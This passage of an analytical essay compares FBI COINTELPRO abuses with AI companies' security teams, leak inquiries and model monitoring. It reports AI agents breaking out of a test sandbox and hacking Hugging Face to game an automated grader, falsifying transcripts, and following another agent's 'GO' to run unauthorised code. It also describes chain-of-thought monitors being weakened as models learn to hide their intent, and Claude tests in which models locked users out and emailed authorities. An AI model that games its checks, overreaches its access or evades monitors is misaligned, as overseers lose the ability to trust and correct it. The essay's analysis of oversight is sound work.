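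The company's reports to the police raise a similar problem. Boguslaw cites a San Francisco Standard story about a man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him but would not show the police his messages, citing its own policy. The man told the Standard he had been joking. Boguslaw sees this as an accusation without evidence, though the refusal could also protect users' privacy.

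*Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes another case, in which Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a user who had threatened its headquarters. Police found no dangerous materials. Anthropic has also reported a threat unrelated to its own safety. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

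All three cases involved an alleged threat of violence, so even a narrow rule could cover them. But Brinsa (2026), a consultant, complains in the commentary *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold for its referrals. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is applying a narrow rule or deciding case by case.

Anthropic has a milder form of the prevention logic. One of its security managers said on the podcast that the goal was to become "proactive and predictive and preventative". But unlike the Bureau, which tried to shrink whole groups, Anthropic is, on the public evidence, looking for individuals whose behaviour is getting worse, which is closer to ordinary protective work.

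The danger is that investigators could treat strong views or protest as early signs of an attack. If they work backwards from an attack, they will find that the attacker held strong views about AI and perhaps went to protests. The document found on the suspect in the Altman case discussed AI's risk to humanity, but AI executives warn about such risks themselves, so holding that view is almost no help in predicting who will throw a firebomb. OpenAI's warning about the former Stop AI associate also named the group. That may have helped staff recognise him, but it could easily have led them to treat the group's other members as suspects. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so.

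The threats have been growing, so it is too early to look for a security team that has run out of work. Companies have one restraint that the Bureau lacked, because they could spend the security team's budget on research instead. But the executives who set that budget probably depend on the team to tell them how serious the threat is. The time to check would be after a quiet year, when the company could cut the team or give it something else to watch.

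Companies also have a motive to confuse embarrassment with danger. One reason the Bureau gave for its New Left programme was that the movement had "viciously and scurrilously attacked the Director and the Bureau". In 1970 the Bureau acted against a group, mostly university teachers and clergymen, who had bought shares in a large corporation to protest about its war production at its annual meeting. It did so partly to stop them from getting publicity or embarrassing the corporation's officials. An AI company's harshest critics can drive away customers and weaken its political support without threatening anyone's safety, and the word "activism" covers them too.

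### What a bounded definition would contain

In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone told the Bureau to investigate only "such conduct as is forbidden by the laws of the United States", not people's opinions. That rule is a good starting point for a company, but slightly too narrow. The man who warned a guard that an executive would be killed may not have been making a threat, but a security team would still be right to write down his name.

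A workable rule could let a company investigate only specific conduct directed at a person or place: a threat, stalking, a break-in, or an attempt to get past security. Before opening a file, the investigator would have to record what the person did. Belonging to a group or holding an opinion about AI would not be enough. The rule should list what it excludes, including peaceful protest, union activity, journalism and criticism of the company.

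The company would also need to separate tracking events from tracking people. It needs a march's time and route to send a car around it, and it can delete both the next day. Collecting names is much harder to limit. An FBI informant in an antiwar group with 55 regular members reported nearly 1,000 names in 18 months. Most of those people were on the group's mailing list or belonged to organisations that worked with it lawfully, including a church and the American Civil Liberties Union.

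Files on people should expire unless new evidence appears, so that nobody has to prove their innocence to get off the list. Adding a new category of threat should require a written decision by someone outside the security team. The FBI's later guidelines set thresholds for opening investigations.

The table compares the two approaches. The middle column gives the widest reading of "activism", not what Anthropic is known to do.

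| Case | "Activism" with no limit | Bounded definition |
|---|---|---|
| A march near an executive's hotel | Research on the march and its organisers | Time and route only, deleted afterwards |
| A post warning that AI will cause extinction | A file on the writer | No file |
| A strike by the company's security guards | Research on the union and its leaders | Plans for replacing the guards, no files on strikers |
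| A former member of a protest group who talks of hurting staff | Files on him and the group | A file on him |
| A threat against an employee's children | A file and a report to the police | A file and a report to the police |

In September 2026, for example, the guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over pay. Anthropic responded by advising its employees to work from home, which it could do without gathering intelligence on the guards.

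A bounded definition would miss an attacker whose only warning sign was his opinions. But a company that tracked opinions to catch him would have to track a very large number of peaceful people and would still have no good way to pick him out.

Writing the rule down would not be enough to make it last. Stone gave his 1924 instruction to J. Edgar Hoover, then the Bureau's acting director. The restriction lasted little more than a decade, and Hoover still ran the Bureau when it targeted the students with the sign.

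## How watching people turned into acting against them

Agents used what they knew about the people on the Bureau's lists to damage those people's marriages, jobs and friendships. The Bureau moved from collecting information to covert action with little difficulty, partly because it had been using covert action against foreign spies for years.

An AI company can also act against people, most obviously by dismissing them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after a leak inquiry, and the company and the researchers still disagree about why.

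### Methods "brought home"

William Sullivan of the Domestic Intelligence Division told the Church Committee that agents had used COINTELPRO's techniques against Soviet spies before the Bureau "brought home" these methods and used them on any organisation it targeted. "We did not differentiate," he said. George Moore, whose section ran the programmes against the Klan and black nationalists, said the Bureau usually placed an informant inside a group, learned what the group was going to do, and used that knowledge to spread distrust and false information.

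This made sense to the officials involved because they believed their wartime operations against foreign agents had worked. The Communist Party had been both a political party and a channel for Soviet espionage, so it was not obvious where foreign counterintelligence ended and domestic work began. Officials then judged the programme against the party a success and used the same methods against other threats they thought equally serious. Moore also offered a simpler explanation, that the Bureau employed "an action-oriented group of people" who saw something happening and wanted to respond.

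Treating dissidents like spies ignores the difference in their rights. Misleading a Soviet agent hinders spying, which he has no right to do, while misleading a member of a peace group hinders speech and organising, which the Constitution protects. A company's investigators could make a similar mistake by treating an employee who talks to outside researchers like one who works for a foreign government.

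### Information that showed where people were vulnerable

Most of the programmes grew out of years of intensive investigation. The Church Committee concluded that these investigations inevitably exposed personal and organisational weaknesses that agents could exploit. An informant reporting on a group's plans would also hear about its members' quarrels, debts and affairs.

The Bureau did not always build files on people before deciding to act against them. In 1967, it set up its programme against Black Nationalist groups at about the same time as the section to investigate them. In the letter opening the programme, it told field offices to gather information on members' "unsavory backgrounds", including immorality and crime. The committee found that agents had collected some details of targets' private lives specifically to use against them.

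This affects which remedy would work. Deleting old files would have made it harder for agents to find a use for information they already had, but it would have done much less to stop agents who had already decided to harm someone and then went looking for material.

### Weighing harm against a "greater good"

Headquarters had to approve every action, and supervisors looked more carefully at the dangerous ones. They weighed the harm to the target against the "greater good" they expected. The New Left supervisor said he would decide whether a letter meant to break up a marriage was "worth it" by considering who the couple were and how much their separation would disrupt the New Left.

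Moore gave a similar account of falsely labelling people as informants. He said officials had to be certain it "served a good purpose", and that as far as he knew nobody in his area had been killed as a result. When committee staff asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure." Field offices had reported at least four assaults as "results" of COINTELPRO actions, two of them on women.

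Institutions normally weigh benefits against harms, but here the officials who estimated the benefit also wanted the action to go ahead, and the person it would harm had no say. According to the Church Committee, the main consideration in approving or refusing a proposal was whether it might embarrass the Bureau, either by attracting criticism or by revealing the Bureau's interest to the target.

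Officials sometimes refused or dropped a plan, but not necessarily because they thought it was wrong. One field office had approval to publicise a Socialist Workers Party candidate's common-law marriage. The office withdrew the plan after she told a news conference that she had no objection to premarital sex, presumably because the publicity could no longer embarrass her.

### Four techniques

The cruellest techniques were a minority of the Bureau's work. About 28 per cent of its efforts aimed to set members of a group against each other or to separate allied groups, and a similar share was propaganda. Nine per cent of approved proposals involved abusing government processes, such as arrests and tax audits. The Bureau spread damaging personal information to families and friends in relatively few cases, but the Church Committee thought these were among the most distressing.

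One letter to a spouse was about an officer of ACTION, a biracial civil rights group, who was also a leader in the local branch of a women's peace organisation. Informants reported that her husband had been asking suspicious questions about her relationships with Black men in ACTION, but they did not know whether his suspicions were true. The Bureau sent him an anonymous letter confirming them, hoping that the "marital tempest" would make both groups lose a leader. Four months later the field office reported that the couple had separated. It acknowledged that the letter was probably not the only cause, but claimed that it "certainly contributed very strongly".

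The Bureau used the term "snitch jacket" for falsely labelling someone as an informant. In San Diego, agents did this to a man who counselled people about the military draft. He had happened to be there when federal agents arrested one draft offender, and had been at a house shortly before they arrested another. The Bureau told a real informant to suggest at a meeting that this was "strange". The field office later reported that the man's colleagues had "completely ostracized" him. The Bureau used the same technique in groups known to have murdered informants.

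The San Diego case is also a warning about leak inquiries. The man was innocent but looked guilty because he had known where two people were shortly before somebody gave them away. A company that lists everyone who had access to a leaked document starts from the same kind of evidence.

The Bureau could contact a target's employer to deprive him of income or get the employer to put pressure on him. It sent an anonymous letter and made three anonymous phone calls to the bishop of a priest who let the Black Panther Party serve breakfasts in his church. The priest was moved to another post shortly afterwards. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but the bishop could have had other reasons for moving him.

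The Bureau also used tax audits. One of the first aims of its programme against the Communist Party was to have the tax authorities investigate underground members who had filed no returns or had used false names. Those investigations at least concerned a suspected tax offence, but the Bureau later used an audit against a professor partly to distract him from his political activities. Someone in his position would struggle to tell such an audit from a routine one.

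Bureau officials argued that reporting offences was part of their job. In reply, the committee distinguished between passing on evidence that agents happened to find and searching for any violation that could be used to "get" someone. Moore admitted that the Bureau would not normally care about health violations, but said that under COINTELPRO it might tell informants to look for them. In another case, the Bureau asked police to arrest a leading Communist for homosexuality and planned to publicise the arrest. It withdrew the request when he stopped working actively for the party.

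### The campaign against King

Martin Luther King's case shows all of these steps in order. The Bureau justified its investigation by alleging Communist influence on him and his movement. According to the Senate committee's separate study of the campaign against him, agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms and recorded his private life. In November 1964 the Bureau mailed him a tape made from these recordings with an anonymous note. One agent testified that the tape was meant to destroy King's marriage. King and his advisers understood the note as a threat to release the recordings unless he killed himself.

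Agents had justified the surveillance that produced the tape on national security grounds, but the tape had nothing to do with Communist influence, and they used it for another purpose. The campaign continued long after the tape. In March 1968, a month before King's murder, headquarters sent a letter listing the goals of its Black Nationalist programme. One goal was to prevent the rise of a "messiah" who could "unify, and electrify" the movement, and the letter named King as a possible one.

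### When an open investigation does the damage

The Bureau could also disrupt a group by investigating it openly. The Church Committee observed that this could do more damage than a covert action, because people can ignore an anonymous letter but not a visit from the FBI. 14 field offices once interviewed contacts of a group called the Revolutionary Union at the same time, to make them think informants had infiltrated the group at a high level.

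Agents could weaken a political group just by interviewing its members, without forging a letter. In the summer of 1968, they interviewed members of a group at Tougaloo College in Mississippi while the students were home on vacation. Informants reported that the students felt someone at the college had betrayed them, and that many took less part in the group afterwards.

These interviews are a closer precedent for a company's leak inquiry than the letters to spouses are. A leak inquiry is usually lawful, and the people questioned know who is asking. A company may have no other way to find out who leaked a secret. But employees who see investigators question a colleague may decide to say less to outsiders, even if the company didn't intend this.

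### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. Such a design is a valuable trade secret, but it is also a safety problem because it leaves monitors less of the chain of thought to read.

OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source. The fullest account here is Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), an Indian newspaper's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In September, OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety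 researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. They had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

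The request to unlock personal phones goes well beyond monitoring work systems. A phone can hold messages from relatives, doctors and journalists, who have no agreement with the company. An employee can refuse, but may reasonably fear that refusing will look like guilt. It is unclear whether all three researchers agreed to unlock their phones.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence. Many people use them to protect their privacy, and safety researchers have more reason than most to worry about hackers. But a company whose staff discuss sensitive work in self-deleting messages loses its best way of checking what they shared, so it would be odd if OpenAI had ignored this.

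OpenAI dismissed the researchers, and the Journal broke the news on 1 October. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the Journal said in its first report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Staff had found the hidden recorder in OpenAI's conference room the day before the news broke. The leak inquiry was already weeks old by then, so the discovery cannot have started it.

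OpenAI told reporters the same day that the three researchers had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

### The researchers' letter

A week later the researchers published a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on OpenAI's safety work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered the allegations they had heard:

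- They denied being the source of the article about Astra and said they did not know who was. They said the leak had harmed their own work, which was to persuade AI companies to agree limits on designs that are hard to monitor.
- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies when dealing with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation. The investigation had no precedent, and the company was still writing the relevant policies while it went on.
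- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email because she had needed it for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it had not done so. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident she told the executive within minutes.
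- They had heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared. They said that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had been unable to answer it.

Some of the denials are stronger than others. The denial about The Information is unqualified, and anyone who found the real source could test it. The researchers say only that they do not "believe" their contacts with outsiders went beyond their jobs. Balesni's statement that he removed sensitive details confirms that he shared documents, so that dispute may be about whether he removed enough. The letter does not mention Signal or Greenblatt.

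Much of the letter is about the people still at OpenAI. The researchers said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) compares the separate accounts that the three also gave on social media. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said OpenAI cited the executive's email as its reason for firing her. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

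### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company also said that its work required a high degree of trust.

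OpenAI did not say which policies each person had broken. It told Forlini that it had found a number of violations, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account, unless OpenAI was distinguishing between his talking to METR and the way he did it.

OpenAI has publicly accused three people of misconduct without giving outsiders any way to check the accusation. An employer can have good reasons for saying little about a dismissal, since details could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect or expose it to a lawsuit.

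### What could explain the dismissals

The most important disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say some were still being written. It would help a lot to settle this if we had the text of the policies as they stood in August and September, written reasons for each dismissal, and a record of how OpenAI had treated other people who did the same things.

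The researchers' theory has some support. All three worked on safety, and two were involved in an investigation that embarrassed the company. The inquiry reportedly began with a leak to a newspaper, but OpenAI has not publicly said that any of them was the source. If Wang's account is right, her stated offence was unrelated to the article.

OpenAI may have had a less sinister reason for choosing these people. An inquiry into a leak about hard-to-monitor models would naturally include staff who worked on monitoring models, because they knew the details and discussed the subject with outsiders. They were also the people most likely to object to the design, so the inquiry reaching critics is weak evidence that OpenAI was looking for them.

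By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition in favour of slowing AI development, so OpenAI evidently did not dismiss everyone who spoke up for caution. It could still have singled out three of the most active, but that narrower claim would need evidence about those three.

The committee's distinction between finding a violation and hunting for one helps here. If investigators looking for the article's source came across a serious breach, OpenAI was entitled to act on it. If they failed to find the source and then searched the three researchers' records for anything that would justify dismissal, the inquiry would look more like the Bureau's use of health inspections. Nothing public shows which happened.

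In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two safety staff, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, which said it was unclear what information they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent AI. He disputed the accusation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal.

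Two episodes are too few to establish a policy of punishing safety researchers, but they point to a problem that could arise without one. Safety researchers probably consult outsiders more than most engineers do, because evaluators and researchers elsewhere work on the same problems. If a company begins an inquiry by looking for employees who talk to outsiders, the inquiry will therefore often reach safety researchers, whatever the company thinks of their views.

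### How the two compare

| | COINTELPRO | OpenAI's dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the action | The Bureau hid its role from targets and the public | The researchers knew who dismissed them, but OpenAI has not published its evidence |
| Aim | To disrupt groups and "neutralize" people | Protecting information, according to OpenAI; punishing concern for safety, according to the researchers |
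| Legality | Some actions may have been crimes, and many interfered with constitutional rights | No known court ruling that OpenAI broke the law |
| Harm | Broken marriages, lost jobs, assaults | Three lost jobs and a public accusation of misconduct |
| Chance to reply | Usually none, because targets did not know whom to answer | Meetings beforehand and a public letter afterwards, but the researchers say OpenAI never raised the memo |
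| Effect on others' speech | Often the purpose of the action | Fear among colleagues, according to the researchers; OpenAI denies acting over speech |

OpenAI's leak inquiry differed greatly from COINTELPRO. OpenAI forged nothing and spread no false rumours, so far as anyone has shown, and the researchers could defend themselves in public within days. The two cases are similar mainly in their effect on other people. The Tougaloo students became less active after ordinary interviews, and OpenAI's staff have now seen colleagues who worked with outside evaluators lose their jobs because of a leak inquiry.

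We don't know how much quieter employees have become. The main evidence is the accounts of three people who had just lost their jobs, although they were well placed to hear from former colleagues. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Even employees who don't believe her account can become more careful if they are unsure which contacts are allowed.

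The dispute soon reached Congress. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In mid-November, it announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR.

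Those agreements make the researchers' request for clear rules more urgent, because more employees will now have to talk to evaluators as part of their jobs. OpenAI could tell them in writing what they may share, through which channels, and whom to ask when unsure. It could then dismiss someone who broke the rules without leaving other employees to guess whether the offence was talking to METR.

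## What misuse of model monitoring would look like

Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on monitoring AI models by reading their reasoning. This kind of monitoring protects people from models, and giving it up would be a serious risk. But the monitoring logs also contain information about the people who instruct the models, so a company could use them against its staff. The company could also let the monitoring get worse until it detects very little.

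### What the monitors record

When an engineer asks a model to fix a program, the company can record the request, the model's chain of thought, the files it opens, the commands it runs and its final answer. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's coding tool, along with checks on proposed code changes and ordinary security monitoring. According to the newsletter Savvymonk, this monitoring covers at least 10 per cent of most employees' prompts. Another model checks code edits and commands, and flags about 10,000 of them a week.

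The chain of thought is valuable for monitoring because the same action can be innocent or dangerous. A model that opens a password file may need it for its task or may be looking for a way around a restriction, and its reasoning often shows which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone.

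Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had recommended that developers invest in this method alongside other safety methods. They acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour, and warned that developers' own design decisions could leave them unable to read models' reasoning.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, working through many steps on their own, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of them got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of this activity.

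OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate, and two METR staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Greenblatt was the outside researcher in OpenAI's later leak inquiry.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. A few refused to take part, while another wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but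 carried on.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The only account of why the monitoring failed therefore comes from OpenAI.

By that account, OpenAI already had monitors reading the chains of thought in many training runs and in "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Instead, its staff noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board.

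OpenAI was therefore monitoring most of its employees' everyday work with coding agents, but not the tests where the models did the damage. It had good reason to monitor coding agents, which can also harm its systems, but it did not match its monitoring to the risk.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the class of its newer Astra, the rule covers every task involving tools, which presumably includes much of its engineers' daily work. The incident justified this expansion, but it also gives OpenAI a fuller record of what its staff do.

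### Searching the safety logs for staff

A manager could search the logs of internal model use for anyone who asked for help with a job application, a complaint to a regulator, or a comparison between the company's test results and its public claims. The company would not have to collect anything new to do this.

At OpenAI, safety alerts already reach people who investigate security incidents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, of which about 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts. Members of the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the alerts. Involving both teams is sensible, because a strange session could involve a misbehaving model or a thief using one. It also means a company would need few organisational changes to start using safety alerts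 to investigate its staff.

Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so people who test models for safety will set off more alerts than their colleagues. A manager who counted alerts without checking their causes could mistake the most diligent testers for the worst offenders.

The logs can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications it saw were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But if an agent can alter the record of what it did, a transcript is weaker evidence against the employee who was using it. There was also so much to read that METR had to leave much of its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", and a company searching its staff's logs would have the same problem.

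A complete ban on using safety logs to investigate staff would go too far. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that companies will use their most capable models internally first, and that this could let power build up without outsiders noticing. They recommend rules on which employees can use these models, enforced by technical monitoring and human review. If nobody could search the logs for misuse by staff, an executive who misused a model would be very hard to catch.

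A company could instead hide employees' names from the people who review safety alerts. To see a name, a reviewer would have to record a reason, such as signs that the employee had told the model to steal something. Someone outside the security team could then check a log of these requests.

### Models that inform on people

An AI assistant would be better placed to inform than most of the FBI's informants were, because employees already tell it about their work all day. It could report the company to outsiders or report employees to the company.

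Developers have paid more attention to outside reporting. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4 had evidence of serious wrongdoing, command-line access and instructions to take initiative. It often took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and the police. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic told the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgement was not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious.

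Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* treats whistleblowing by a model with access to government secrets as a possible leak. It recommends monitoring such models continuously, as agencies monitor people with access to classified networks.

A model can misunderstand what it sees, and someone could plant false evidence to make it accuse an innocent person, much as the FBI falsely labelled people as informants. OpenAI found that agents in the Hugging Face incident did not always distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code but ran it after another agent posted "GO".

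These reasons apply equally when a model reports an employee to the company's security team. But a company has much less incentive to prevent internal reports, which give it information, than outside reports, which can embarrass it. A model that passed on engineers' complaints but kept quiet about its employer's misconduct would be acting as the company's informant.

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has trained a model to inform on its staff in this way. OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to look for leakers, but it answers investigators' questions, so it is closer to a search tool. The more likely route is the one in the title of Brinsa's commentary on Claude, where the model can't report anyone but someone at the company can. An employee whose prompts reach an investigator may not care much whether the model sent them or a monitor found them. A company could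 reduce the uncertainty by telling staff in writing which conversations it reviews, what triggers a report and who receives it.

### Making money from safety data

Safety monitoring can also give a company commercially useful information. Logs of customers' conversations could show which customers are building a rival product or would pay more for a feature. Other technology companies have used security data for commercial purposes. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the US government accused it of targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security.

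No comparable case involving a frontier developer's safety logs seems to be public. Anthropic has reused customers' conversations for research, which is a more defensible purpose. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a project covering about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside groups, one of them METR. The conversations came from individual subscribers and free users, not business customers. The researchers never received the raw transcripts, and Anthropic releases only aggregate findings. That arrangement protects privacy fairly well, and a company could use something similar to study how its own staff use models without reading any one person's prompts.

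The most tempting commercial use of monitoring may be training, because each flagged transcript is an example of behaviour the company wants its product to avoid. Training a model on these examples can ruin the monitoring if the company penalises what the model writes in its reasoning, even though the training sounds like a safety improvement.

### Monitoring that reassures without detecting

Suppose a company lowers a model's score whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models were penalised for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

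Google later did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

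Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, going by how often words related to cheating appeared. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs rose in line with the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the figures would be roughly these:

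| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone judging the model by its wording would have thought it was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. The wording stayed about the same in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, so the penalty probably caused the change. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so a monitor would have caught many of them.

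A company can also weaken its monitoring by how it designs a model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, calls the technique that makes Astra's reasoning less visible "recurrent depth". Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, argues that the technique could make monitoring difficult or impossible, although the monitor would still run and produce reports.

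Anthropic had a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped its filters from blocking dangerous biological content. It also turned off the logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later used a model to search everything people had typed during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. The search was justified, but it shows how easily a company can retrieve hundreds of its employees' conversations by subject.

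Keeping all transcripts does not help much if nobody reads them in time. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

Reading only a sample leaves gaps too. If a monitor reads a random 10 per cent of prompts, the chance that it reads at least one of *k* prompts involving misbehaviour is 1 − 0.9^*k*. That is 65 per cent for ten such prompts, but only 10 per cent for one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find habits, but it would probably miss a single disastrous act. According to a blog post at ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use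 of its sensitive computing clusters. Closing that gap would mean recording more of what staff do, which makes limits on reusing those records more important.

A lack of alerts is hard to interpret for the same reasons. OpenAI's monitor of coding agents produced no alerts at the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. This could mean that the models did not scheme or that the monitor failed to detect scheming. OpenAI says the monitor caught every incident that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice.

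A better test is to plant misbehaviour without telling the reviewers and measure how much of it they catch. A developer could publish that figure and the share of its model use that it monitors. Without both figures, it could not show its staff that they were getting any safety in return for the privacy they give up.

### Whether a model can be a victim

Some people would object that the model is also under surveillance. Whether surveillance could wrong the model depends largely on whether it has experiences or interests of its own, which is disputed. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies ideas from staff security to AI systems, but holds that language models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. Anthropic began a research programme on model welfare in 2025 and said it was deeply uncertain about the question. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division,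 argued the same year that there was no evidence that models were conscious and that companies should avoid building models that seem conscious.

COINTELPRO is little help in judging whether monitoring could wrong the models themselves. The Church Committee's complaint rested on rights of speech and association, which citizens need to govern themselves and models do not have. The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated and organised, and some called themselves a "collective", but a good monitor would have stopped them. If models can be harmed, the case for protecting them has to rest on their welfare. Someone who took their welfare seriously would probably worry more about how companies train and use models than about who reads the models' logs.

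## Why supervisors did not stop the programme

Someone has to check who searches a company's monitoring logs, and why. The Bureau had several levels of such supervision. Headquarters had to approve each COINTELPRO action, inspectors reviewed the work every year, and the attorney general was formally in charge of the Bureau. The programmes still ran for nearly fifteen years, and the Bureau closed them only after a burglary threatened to expose them.

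### Approval by the section that wanted the action

For most of COINTELPRO's history, none of the officials who reviewed a proposed action had the job of arguing against it. The letters that opened the programmes required field offices to get specific authorisation from headquarters before acting, but a proposal went first to a supervisor in the section that was already investigating the target. According to the Church Committee, his recommendation then went up the same chain of command to the assistant director who ran the Domestic Intelligence Division, and often on to Hoover.

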